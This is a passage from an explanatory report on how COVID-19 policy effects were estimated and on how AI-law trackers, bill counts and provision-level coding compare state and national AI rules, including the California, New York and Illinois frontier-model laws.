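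Agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Johns Hopkins' *Ranking the effectiveness of worldwide COVID-19 government interventions*, a review of the study, points out that all four relied on similar assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, all four can be wrong in the same direction. The researchers also checked their results against two other datasets, but one, from the World Health Organization, included the CCCSL's own records.

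Some results depend on how countries counted cases. Expanding testing appeared to raise Rt in the CCCSL data, presumably because it uncovered more infections, but in the WHO data testing was among the measures that reduced Rt. Advising people to keep their distance appeared to work nearly as well as legally requiring it. Governments often gave such advice early, when people were first becoming alarmed, so the estimate may include the effect of that alarm.

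Even the ranking of measures is uncertain. *COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention portfolio effectiveness and risk communication predominance* used the same dataset and a similar model, but found that communicating risk to the public mattered most, rather than closing the places where people gather.

### Why the comparison can mislead

In May 2020 Andrew Goodman-Bacon and Jan Marcus published a paper on using difference-in-differences to study COVID-19 policies and on how the method can go wrong. Most of the difficulties arise because governments did not choose their policies at random.

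**Governments act when cases rise.** The governor of State A may have closed restaurants because cases there were accelerating. If cases were on course to reach 1,000 a week, the ban prevented 40 percent of them, not the 25 percent estimated from the comparison. The comparison can also overstate a policy's effect. When a government acts in an unusually bad week, the next week will often be better regardless of the policy. Hsiang and colleagues assumed that the dates of policies did not depend on how fast cases were growing. Johns Hopkins found their argument for this reasonable but could not rule out that the assumption was wrong.

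**People change their behavior before an order.** If residents of State A had already begun avoiding restaurants, cases might have reached only 650 without the ban, so the ban would have prevented about 8 percent of them. Stoto and colleagues recommend comparing states or regions within one country, partly because national alarm affects all of them. But this doesn't help when a local outbreak prompts both residents and the local government to act.

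Voluntary caution may have mattered a great deal. Lim, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes* that deaths per person varied more than a hundredfold between countries in the first two years of the pandemic, although most had adopted similar measures. The strictness of the measures, national income and the age of the population explained only a small part of this variation. Their model assumes that people respond to the risk they perceive, so a good fit shows only that this response could explain the differences.

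Infections show up in case counts days later and in death counts weeks later, so a regression that assumes too short a delay misses a policy's effect, while one that assumes too long a delay may pick up the effect of another measure. *Effects of government policies on the spread of COVID-19 worldwide* used Oxford's data on 17 policies in 90 countries and tried delays of 0, 3, 7, 10 and 14 days. Contact tracing and containment policies were significant in countries that had two waves of infection, while closures and economic and health policies were significant in countries that had three. This grouping is a problem because a country's policies may have affected how many waves it had.

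A spillover is an effect of one jurisdiction's rule on people or firms in another. If State A bans restaurant dining and its residents drive to restaurants in State B, cases rise in State B, and a comparison of the two states overstates the ban's effect. If the ban instead means that fewer infected people travel to State B, cases fall in both states and the comparison understates the effect. Spillovers can also matter between countries. *Data science approaches to confronting the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that used mobile phone data to estimate travel between European countries and found that coordinating when countries lifted and reimposed measures was important for containing the virus.

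**Testing may change along with policy.** A state that imposes a mask mandate may expand testing in the same month and so find more cases. Stoto and colleagues suggest checking outcomes that the mandate should not affect, such as how long laboratories take to return results. If results arrive faster in states with a mandate, their testing systems are probably better, and their case counts are not comparable with those of other states.

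### When places adopt a rule at different times

When places adopt a rule one after another (staggered adoption), the standard panel regression can give the wrong answer even if trends are parallel and the data are perfect. This is because it uses places that already have the rule as a comparison for places that are just adopting it.

In the next example, a rule lowers some outcome by 10 in its first period and by 30 in its second. Without the rule, the outcome would stay at 100:

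| Period | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 (rule starts) | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 (rule starts) |

When State A adopts the rule, its outcome falls by 10 while State B's stays the same, so the estimate is −10. When State B adopts the rule one period later, its outcome also falls by 10, but State A's falls by another 20 because the rule's effect there is still growing. The estimate is now −10 − (−20) = +10, as if the rule did harm. With these numbers, the standard regression averages the two estimates to zero, although the rule worked in both states.

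Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the standard regression estimate is a weighted average of all such comparisons. The bias arises when a rule's effect changes over time, which is likely with an infectious disease because each infection prevented this week also prevents others later. American chatbot laws also take effect on different dates, so an evaluation of them could have the same bias.

In 2021, Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, and separately Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham, published methods that avoid this problem by not using places already under the rule as the comparison group. In the example, that leaves only the correct estimate of −10 for the first period. These methods cannot estimate the effect in the second period, because by then every state has the rule. Since so many countries acted at almost the same time in March 2020, these methods would have had few places left to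 compare.

### Thirty-six studies under review

In *Problems with evidence assessment in COVID-19 health policy impact evaluation*, Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2022) assessed how well researchers dealt with these difficulties. Among journal articles listed in PubMed, a medical research database, by 26 November 2020, they found 36 whose main purpose was to estimate the effect of actual policies on COVID-19 outcomes. Most of these examined stay-at-home orders.

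The reviewers set nine articles aside because of their design. Eight had only compared outcomes before and after a policy, and one had compared places at a single time. Three reviewers then assessed each of the remaining 27, first separately and then together:

| Check | Studies that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| The study shows the outcome over time in a graph | 20 |
| The mathematical form suits the outcome | 5 |
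| The study allows a suitable delay before the policy takes effect | 19 |
| No other uncontrolled change could explain the result | 3 |
| The design is appropriate overall | 4 |

Many studies failed the check on mathematical form because they assumed case counts grew in a straight line, the same mistake that made the dining ban look harmful. Most failed the check on other changes because governments introduced other policies at about the same time.

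The 2021 version of the review, *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, reports that the reviewers disagreed widely at first. Their agreement on the overall rating was only 0.16 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Working alone, they approved the design in 45 percent of assessments, but after discussion they approved only 11 percent of the studies. In 21 of 27 cases, the final rating matched the lowest of the three reviewers' initial ratings. The team believes that discussion revealed more flaws, but the same pattern would appear if the group adopted its harshest member's view.

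The reviewers also applied a minimum standard, so a study that passed could still have other faults. They did not cover preprints or studies that mainly simulated epidemics. Haber and colleagues stress that the lack of strong studies does not mean the policies had no effect. They considered some of the studies close to the best possible under the circumstances, and expected the evidence on the policies' harms to be about as weak.

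### Nearly 100,000 models

A study usually reports one main model, although its authors could reasonably have chosen a different outcome, delay or set of countries. In a 2024 paper in *Science Advances*, Eran Bendavid of Stanford and Chirag Patel of Harvard examined how much such choices matter using a multiverse analysis, which runs a large number of the plausible models.

The study linked daily data on 16 government responses in 181 countries during 2020 and 2021 to four outcomes: cases, infections, COVID-19 deaths and excess deaths from all causes. Combining the possible modeling choices gave 99,736 models, an average of more than 1,500 for each pairing of a response with an outcome.

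In 42 percent of the models, outcomes improved after governments became stricter. Bendavid and Patel found that neither helpful nor unhelpful results were clearly more common in subsets of the results, such as the models of cases. They summed up their view in the title of a later article for the news site STAT, *100,000 models show that not much was learned*.

The result is a strong reason for caution about any study that reports only a few models, since another choice of model could have reversed its conclusion. But it is weak evidence that the policies failed. Counting models gives a badly designed one as much weight as a good one, and running more of them does not cancel an error they share. Governments tended to tighten their rules as cases rose, so a model that does not fully account for this will often show strict rules preceding bad outcomes, even if the rules helped. The 42 percent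 figure could therefore arise whether or not the policies worked.

### What the broader reviews concluded

The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, reached a much more favorable conclusion in its 2023 report *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*. The report drew on reviews of research into masks, distancing, testing and tracing, border controls and other measures, and found clear evidence that combinations of measures had substantially reduced transmission. The effect of each measure was less certain because governments had usually introduced several at once.

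*The effects of public health and social measures*, a 2024 overview of systematic reviews by Fadlallah, El-Jardali and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion with less confidence. It found that measures may be effective, particularly in combination, but rated most of the evidence as low-certainty. The evidence on unintended harms was even less certain.

*What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2025) is the most skeptical of these reviews. It cites many studies that found the pandemic's course was largely independent of government measures, and contrasts them with modeling studies that found an effect. But the weaknesses that Haber and colleagues identified apply to negative findings too, because a study that cannot separate a policy's effect from everything else happening at the time cannot show that the policy failed.

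The Royal Society and Bendavid and Patel disagree less than their headline findings suggest. The Royal Society's firmest conclusion was about combined measures, while Bendavid and Patel showed how unstable the results of ordinary cross-country regressions are. Both findings could be right if many measures worked in combination and governments imposed them in response to rising cases.

### Which findings held up

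The best-supported conclusion is that the combined measures of spring 2020 slowed the virus. The models of Flaxman's and Brauner's teams and Hsiang's regressions all point to this. The joint effect seems to have been large, and researchers could estimate it without separating measures that had started a few days apart. Its exact size is much less certain, because these estimates attribute some of the effect of voluntary caution to government measures. The figures of 3.1 million deaths and half a billion infections prevented are therefore probably too high.

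Gathering limits and school and university closures ranked high in both Brauner's and Haug's studies. The two teams used different policy data and methods, which makes their agreement more convincing. But both studied only the first wave, so the results may not hold for later ones.

Both teams also found that a stay-at-home order added fairly little once other measures were in place. This is probably the most useful finding for governments, because it suggests that a smaller set of restrictions could sometimes replace a full lockdown. Haug and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although they found that the effects of distancing measures and travel restrictions varied considerably between countries.

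The precise figures for single measures and the finer details of the rankings did not hold up. More accurate trackers would have helped only a little, because so many measures began at the same time. Haber and colleagues expected better evidence from studies of whole packages of measures and from periods of reopening, when governments tended to change fewer things at once.

*Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* reviews 36 studies, none of them a randomized trial, and recommends more practical trials that researchers can run as part of introducing a policy. For example, a government that planned to reopen schools one district at a time could have drawn lots to decide the order. The districts still waiting would then have been a fair comparison group, because only chance would have determined which went first.

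## What current trackers and rankings of AI rules record

Most trackers of AI rules cover only the early steps of the process that the pandemic teams followed. Their staff record which rules exist and sort them by subject, but rarely score how strict the rules are. The trackers differ in what counts as one entry, who updates them and, most of all, which rules they include.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), an inventory of government initiatives. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at Purdue University launched AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, in 2024. It collects documents and tags them by theme. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues,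 2024) sets out the archive's rules. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, compiled by Simpson, Denney and colleagues and published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, provides legal summaries by country. For US states, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, keeps a list of AI bills. Nonprofits, law firms, lobbying firms and trade associations also keep lists.

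| Tracker | One entry is | Coverage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD navigator | A policy initiative | More than 80 jurisdictions and organizations | Rolling, by national officials and OECD experts |
| AGORA | A document, or one part of a long law | More than 1,000 documents, with a strong US tilt | Rolling, by university teams |
| IAPP global tracker | A jurisdiction | Selected countries on six continents | Latest full update announced in February 2026 |
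| NCSL list | A bill | US states, Washington, D.C., and territories | Rolling |
| Future of Privacy Forum chatbot tracker | A bill that has passed at least one chamber | US states and Congress | Weekly |

The OECD relies on contact points, officials whom governments have named to report on their own policies, and each entry shows who submitted it and when. These officials know their country's policies and can read them in the original language, which the Oxford pandemic team needed multilingual volunteers to do. But they have little reason to report that their own government's strategy has lapsed. Entries also range from national strategies to binding laws, so the number of entries for a country is a poor guide to how much it regulates.

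The IAPP's summaries are the easiest to read. Each has a short commentary on a jurisdiction's laws and policies and on related fields such as privacy, although only members can see the full content. Simpson and colleagues note that the tracker omits some countries and some initiatives in the countries it covers. Since the tracker's full update in February 2026, Colorado has replaced its AI law, Illinois has enacted a law on frontier models and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. A reader in December therefore has to check the date of each entry.

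Trackers that serve a particular clientele are narrower. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) describes the law firm's tracker, which covers only enacted state laws on consumer transparency, health care and employment. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), also from a law firm, covers only selected topics in five states. The IAPP's separate US tracker covers bills that apply to private organizations across all sectors, so it would leave out a law about health insurers' use of AI. Narrow laws of that kind made up most of what states passed in 2026.

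### What AGORA includes and how it tags it

AGORA's staff include a law, regulation, standard or similar document only if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI, and each of those two conditions excludes many documents.

"Directly" rules out laws older than modern machine learning, even if they apply to AI. This excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but not a federal guidance document that applies it to discriminatory algorithms. "Substantively" rules out documents that mention AI only in passing, such as a bill that refers to it just in its introductory findings. A rule on algorithmic decision-making can qualify without using the words "artificial intelligence." One person decides whether to include each document and can consult colleagues on hard cases.

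Arnold and colleagues exclude general laws, such as securities regulation and accident liability, from AGORA because the list of such laws has no clear end. This keeps the archive manageable but makes countries that rely on existing law look less active. In *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026), who built a search system for AI rules, describe the United Kingdom's approach as guidance issued by existing regulators. AGORA could include that guidance but not the statutes that give it force.

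AGORA's team splits up long laws such as the annual US defense authorization act, which runs to hundreds of pages, most of them unrelated to AI. Each AI provision gets its own entry, so the number of entries in AGORA can't be used as a count of laws.

After the screening, an annotator reads the whole document and decides which of 77 tags apply. The tags fall into five groups:

| Group | What the tags describe | Example |
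|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Features of an AI system that make harm more likely | Bias |
| Harms | The damage that the document is meant to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety |
| Governance strategies | What the document does about AI | Evaluation |
| Incentives | What people gain by complying or lose by not complying | Access to business opportunities |
| Application domains | The sector concerned | Transportation |

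The codebook gives a sample text for many tags. The sample for "bias" is a rule that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The rule would presumably also get the "evaluation" tag, which covers audits. Annotators consider only the operative text, tag only what it states or clearly implies, and ignore anything unrelated to AI. By May 2024 the median document had eight tags, and one had 43.

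The definition of "evaluation" covers both requiring evaluations and encouraging them, so a statute with fines and a voluntary guideline can have the same tag. Anyone comparing two countries by their tags would miss the difference in force that Schwab and colleagues found among the middle powers. In July 2024 the tags also applied to whole documents, so users had to find the relevant clause in the full text, which AGORA publishes. Recording what each clause demands, and of whom, requires finer coding.

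A second annotator then reviews every document and discusses disagreements with the first. As in Oxford's reviews, the reviewer can see the first annotator's answers, but AGORA's team reviews each record before publishing it, while Oxford's team published first. To test the procedure, AGORA's team gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. The pairs' agreement was 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure suited to tags that rarely apply, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1.

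That is a good result, but it is not comparable with the agreement rate of Oxford's volunteers, who had to decide whether a policy existed and also choose a step on a scale. The sample was also so small that a tag that fits one document in twenty would have come up about once.

In July 2024, 140 of the 168 fully tagged documents were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. The archive has since passed 1,000 documents, according to CSET, which still hosts it. Teams from Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are joining the work of finding and tagging documents. MIT researchers have also used language models to classify the archive's contents.

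### Why the bill counts differ

Counts of American AI bills vary depending on who is counting, and the groups that publish them have different purposes. MultiState, a firm that follows legislation for hundreds of clients, publishes its totals in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. CAID, a data center at the University of Denver, runs the *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, published *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum, the nonprofit behind the chatbot tracker, has members from industry, academia and civic groups, and it also counted bills for *The State of State AI* (2025).

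Other groups often pass NCSL's figures on to the public. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), from the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, cites the NCSL total for March 2026. *Halfway Through 2026* (2026), from the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog, cites the July total. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) gives NCSL's figure for bills aimed at the private sector.

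| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Bills on anything related to AI | 1,208 | – |
| NCSL | AI bills | More than 1,000 | More than 800 by 20 March; more than 1,300 by late July |
| Engine | AI-related bills, with no definition given | – | More than 1,500 by mid-year |
| CAID | Bills with AI as their main subject | 657 | – |
| NCSL, private sector only | Bills aimed at private organizations | 589 | – |
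| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private AI development or use | 210 | – |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Chatbot bills only | – | 126 |
| Babwah Brennen | Enacted AI laws, without data center laws | 159 | 109 by 1 July |

The date of a count matters most for 2026. NCSL's total grew by about 500 bills between March and July, so two articles citing the same list a few months apart can seem to contradict each other. Dates cannot explain why Engine's figure is higher than NCSL's, because Engine's appeared earlier. Engine may have used a broader definition or included bills left over from 2025. Trackers have to decide whether to count leftover bills because, by MultiState's count, 23 of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026 let unfinished bills carry over.

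Differences in how trackers define an AI bill explain most of the gap between their 2025 counts. MultiState includes anything that any of its clients might call AI, such as self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items for AI education. CAID's main count, which is about half of MultiState's, leaves out bills in which AI is only a tool within another policy area. In Colorado, CAID (2026) recorded 108 AI-related bills from 2021 to early 2026, but AI was the main subject of only 38, of which 13 became law. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills likely to create duties for companies, about a sixth of MultiState's total.

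Counting laws instead of bills narrows the range only a little. In MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the firm sorted the 136 laws it had found by November 2025:

- 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by restricting who may make or share them.
- 19 bound only government agencies.
- 26 imposed no duties at all.
- 26 imposed duties on private developers or users of AI.

The last figure is close to the 20 bills that the Future of Privacy Forum counted as passed in 2025, because both groups were looking for laws that companies have to follow. Even this short list has debatable entries, such as a Utah act that does little more than delay the expiration of an earlier AI law.

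MultiState's year-end total was 144 laws in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* and 145 on its tracker page. Babwah Brennen's total was higher, at 159, even though he counted data center laws separately, and the published definitions do not explain the difference. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives a much lower figure of roughly 100 laws in 38 states. That figure probably leaves out the second half of the year, because it is closer to Babwah Brennen's mid-2025 count of 121 laws in 39 states than to his final count.

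Legislators in New York and several other states introduce two matching bills to pass one law. MultiState merges New York's pairs in its list of laws but counts both in its list of bills, so the share of bills that become law looks smaller than it is.

These choices have political consequences. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, cited 1,200 state bills to argue that states were heading in fifty different directions and that Congress should preempt their laws. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) disputed that picture in a memo, noting that states had enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025. Both used figures of the kind MultiState publishes. Neither the count of bills nor the count of enacted laws measures how many duties a company faces, since only 26 of those 1,136 bills, about 2 percent, became laws that bind private developers or users.

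The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, released its own review of state AI bills on 1 December 2026. CCIA (2026) warns of "increasingly fragmented requirements" and calls for a national approach. An association with that goal has no reason to define "AI bill" narrowly. This does not make its list wrong, but anyone quoting a total from an interested group should first check how the group decided which bills to count.

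These counts are most reliable for comparing one tracker's totals over time. Babwah Brennen, using the same method each time, found 121 AI laws by July 2025 and 109 by July 2026. ABC News quoted the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director as saying that the number of bills rose over the same period. Legislators therefore seem to have proposed more bills in 2026 but passed slightly fewer, at least in the first half of the year.

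### Ranking countries

Unlike trackers, rankings give each country a score. According to the *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, an online catalog of trackers, the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, covers 195 countries, and an index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, covers more than 75.

Oxford Insights rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Its 2024 index averaged three equally weighted scores, for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The Center for AI and Digital Policy scores countries on twelve questions about democratic values, such as whether a country has endorsed the OECD's AI principles and whether an independent body oversees AI. Each "yes" earns one point and each "partly" half a point, so all twelve questions count equally.

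The Global Index on Responsible AI, first published in 2024, compared 138 countries on 19 topics, including human rights. It covered government frameworks, what governments had done to carry them out, and the work of universities, companies and civil society.

The United States came first in Oxford Insights' 2024 readiness index, although it had no general federal AI law. The Netherlands came first in the Global Index on Responsible AI. These results are compatible because the indices measure different things. A large technology industry raises a country's readiness score, regardless of what the country's laws require of that industry.

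Like the Stringency Index, these scores can be the same for very different policies, and they are further removed from the law. None of the three shows whether one country's AI rules are stricter than another's. Rankings can also make the laws harder to find. Ford and colleagues found that their search system often placed secondary sources, such as the Center for AI and Digital Policy's index, above the laws they describe, so they had to program it to favor enacted legislation.

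### What the trackers miss

The gaps in AI trackers resemble those in the pandemic data. Ford and colleagues tried to balance their collection of 242 documents by region but ended up with 95 from four North American jurisdictions and 13 from eleven African ones. Of the 68 jurisdictions, 45 had only one document. When the researchers asked the system to compare the national AI strategies of Egypt and India, it described Egypt's in detail but had almost nothing on India's. They attribute the imbalance to which documents are publicly available, and warn that it does not reflect how active governments are.

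Only 47 of the 242 documents were in a language other than English, and AGORA also concentrates on English documents. AGORA's team cautions that an archive of written texts leaves out unwritten practices, which may matter more in places with fewer formal rules.

Most trackers also omit local AI rules, such as those in New York, San Jose and Baltimore, according to the *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*. Lists of state laws leave out the temporary bans on new data centers that Babwah Brennen reports in dozens of cities.

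Voluntary commitments, industry standards and ethical guidelines, often called soft law, are even harder to collect. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch cataloged more than 160 sets of ethical guidelines before its list became inactive in 2024, as many pandemic trackers did when their funding ended. A tracker that covered only statutes would have missed most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found.

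A missing entry in an AI tracker is therefore hard to interpret. Oxford's data has a code for a search that found nothing, but an archive has entries only for documents that someone has found, so users cannot tell a country without AI rules from one that nobody has searched. Trackers could fix this by also recording completed searches that found no rule. AGORA comes close for one set of documents. Its team reports that it includes every AI-relevant US federal law and regulation enacted from 2020 to 2023, so if none of them has a particular tag, that is evidence that no federal law or regulation enacted in those years covered that subject.

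For anyone who wants to know whether rules work, the most serious gap is in enforcement data. The law firm Akin and the company Holistic AI follow enforcement actions and lawsuits, but systematic records of penalties and compliance are scarce. A law can also be enacted and never enforced. Colorado passed its broad AI law in 2024, delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, after a court order had paused enforcement. The replacement takes effect in January 2027. A list of enacted laws could include all three acts, although no company has yet had to comply with either version.

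## Coding what an AI law requires

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws regulating frontier models, but in December 2026 only California's applies, and only Illinois's includes a duty, starting in 2028, to hire an independent auditor. To compare such laws, a coder has to split each one into separate duties and record for each duty who must do what, for which systems, from what date, with what legal force and under what penalty.

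A tracker needs to code each duty in a law separately, because the answers can differ from one duty to another. In California, every frontier developer has to publish a short report when it releases a new model, with details such as the model's intended uses. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also have to publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A single answer under "who must comply" would be wrong for one of these duties.

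### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues coded twenty jurisdictions this way for their study of middle powers. Five researchers did the work between 8 June and 30 July 2026, with one researcher for each jurisdiction. They looked for provisions in four areas, which follow a risk from before a model's release until after it has done harm:

- **Systemic risk assessment.** Someone must assess risks serious enough to disrupt a whole sector or cause grave harm.
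- **Evaluation and verification.** Someone must test a model or check claims about it. A duty to carry out a yearly audit doesn't count if the text fails to specify what the audit examines.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring.** The document bans a use, a capability or an outcome, or sets up a way to detect breaches of a ban.
- **Serious incident reporting.** Someone must notify others after serious harm has occurred. Rules on near misses don't count.

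The researchers first had to decide which documents belonged in the study, so they put each candidate through eight steps:

1. Confirm the jurisdiction.
2. Check whether the document defines general-purpose AI or a recognized type of it, such as generative AI.
3. Check whether it is a national strategy, action plan or white paper. These skip step 4.
4. Check whether it directs an identified actor to do something.
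5. Check whether it has provisions in the four areas that respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI.
6. Exclude it if it has expired or a newer document has fully replaced it.
7. Classify its legal form.
8. Decide whether it is in scope.

A document had to pass step 2 or step 5, but did not need to pass both. Step 5 required the provision itself to address the risk, so mentioning the rise of chatbots as background was not enough. Loss of control over an AI system always qualified as a risk, as did help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

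This test excluded the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, because the convention covers AI systems in general. Eight of the jurisdictions had negotiated or signed it, but the data leave that out, so a study with a wider scope would show them doing more.

For the 101 documents that passed, the researchers copied each relevant provision word for word and coded it with a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted answers. For example, the party that bears a duty could be a provider, a deployer (an organization that uses the system) or a public authority. Legal force had four levels: hard law, soft law such as regulators' guidance, strategies, and non-binding texts such as bills. Fixed answers make provisions countable, but the list has to cover the provisions that the team finds, so the codebook went through fourteen major versions as new cases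 appeared.

The researchers also recorded a confirmed absence when a completed search found no rule. A search was complete once a researcher had used the same search terms as for every other jurisdiction, checked every type of official source and shown the results to an outside expert who knew of nothing further. Otherwise, the researcher entered the code "coverage uncertain". The Oxford team distinguished a 0 from a blank in the same way. South Africa has a confirmed absence in all four areas because its only candidate was a draft national policy that it withdrew in April 2026.

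The data contain 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. The absences are not a count of gaps in national law, because four areas in twenty jurisdictions make only 80 combinations. Many of them must record something narrower than a gap in a whole jurisdiction, presumably an area that one document left out.

### Wide coverage, little force

Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but that count includes Chile, whose only provisions are in a bill that had not passed. Eleven jurisdictions cover all four areas, though France and Germany do so only because EU law applies there. Only five have more than one provision in every area. Japan and Kenya have economy-wide provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any of them.

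Coding each provision also shows who has to act. Public authorities have 46 percent of the duties to assess systemic risk, and the United Kingdom accounts for a third of those. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require anyone to share the results with an authority. An inventory that recorded only "risk assessment" for each country would leave out these details.

The study has limits that would affect most similar trackers. The researchers coded nothing adopted after 30 July 2026, three days before the EU began to enforce the AI Act, and they expect their findings to be out of date within months. Because one researcher coded each jurisdiction, the study gives little idea of how often two coders would agree. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction, but they worked from the researchers' own reports or discussed them in interviews, so they could more easily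 notice a missing law than question a doubtful code.

Schwab and colleagues also built their four areas partly from the EU's AI Act, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's wide coverage. Their counts also depend on how a document is divided, because by default each section gets one record. The Illinois law on frontier models, for example, puts its rules on safety frameworks, model reports and audits in a single section. Splitting them into three sections would have raised the count without adding any duty. The public can download the lists of documents, government bodies and definitions but has to request the coded provisions, so outsiders can't easily recode them.

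### Three frontier laws on the same fields

The study left out American laws, but its approach also works for the three state laws on frontier models. The codes below come from the statutes: the California text in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Information on the Illinois penalties comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

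| Field | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a covered model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developers publish a safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Developers publish a report on each new model | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
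| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers file a statement with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three laws define "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" in almost identical words, which makes them unusually easy to compare. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the two states' laws as minor but meaningful.

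Even so, coders can get these laws wrong. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares them in a similar table, codes New York as having neither a fee to cover the state's costs nor a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the required statement. Section 1428 of the New York act contains both, and so does the codified version in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The table also codes California as not requiring monthly updates to whistleblowers, but large developers there have to provide them.

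Another row in the KPMG table suggests how such errors arise. It records whether developers must file a statement with the Illinois emergency management agency. New York developers file theirs with a different agency, so the entry for New York has to be "no". A field should describe the duty in general terms, such as "files a statement with a state agency", to fit any state's law. This will matter more if other states pass such laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

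Coders also need to work from the final text of a law. New York first passed an audit duty similar to the one in Illinois, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Anyone who coded the earlier version would record a duty that the final law does not impose.

The Illinois act's duty to report on new models is also hard to date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the act takes effect, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The reporting duty has no date of its own, so it presumably applies from 2027. But large developers must summarize in their reports the risk assessments made under their frameworks, and the act does not require those frameworks until 2028. A coder has to pick a date and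 explain the doubt in a note.

### What a strictness scale can rank

An ordinal scale like Oxford's would work for a single duty. For the reporting of critical safety incidents, it could look like this:

| Code | Rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | A completed search found no rule |
| 1 | The government recommends that developers report incidents |
| 2 | Developers must report incidents but have more than three days |
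| 3 | Developers must report incidents within three days |
| Blank | Nobody has completed a search |

California would get a 2, and New York and Illinois would get a 3 from January 2027. The ranking is fair because the three laws cover the same kinds of developers and incidents. In California the reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, while in New York and Illinois a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough, but this small difference doesn't change the ranking.

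The same scale would be misleading if it included the EU. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found no direct counterpart to California's "critical safety incident" in the EU's AI Act. When two laws count different events as incidents, the one with the shorter deadline isn't necessarily stricter.

Penalties are also hard to rank by their maximum amounts. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Colorado's new law on automated decisions has a maximum of $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. But fifty violations in Colorado could cost as much as one in California, and Colorado's law may well produce more violations because it covers decisions about individual consumers, while California's, as KPMG notes, covers only a few companies.

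The problems grow when a tracker adds duties together. Suppose it gives a state one point for each of these six duties in force: publishing a safety framework, reporting on new models, reporting incidents, undergoing an audit, filing a statement and protecting whistleblowers.

| Date | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 January 2027 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
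| 1 January 2028 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

On 1 January 2027, New York, California and Illinois will have the same score but different sets of duties. New York's act will have no whistleblower rules, California will not require developers to file a statement, and Illinois will not yet require a safety framework. Weighting the duties could break the tie, but nobody has the evidence to choose the weights.

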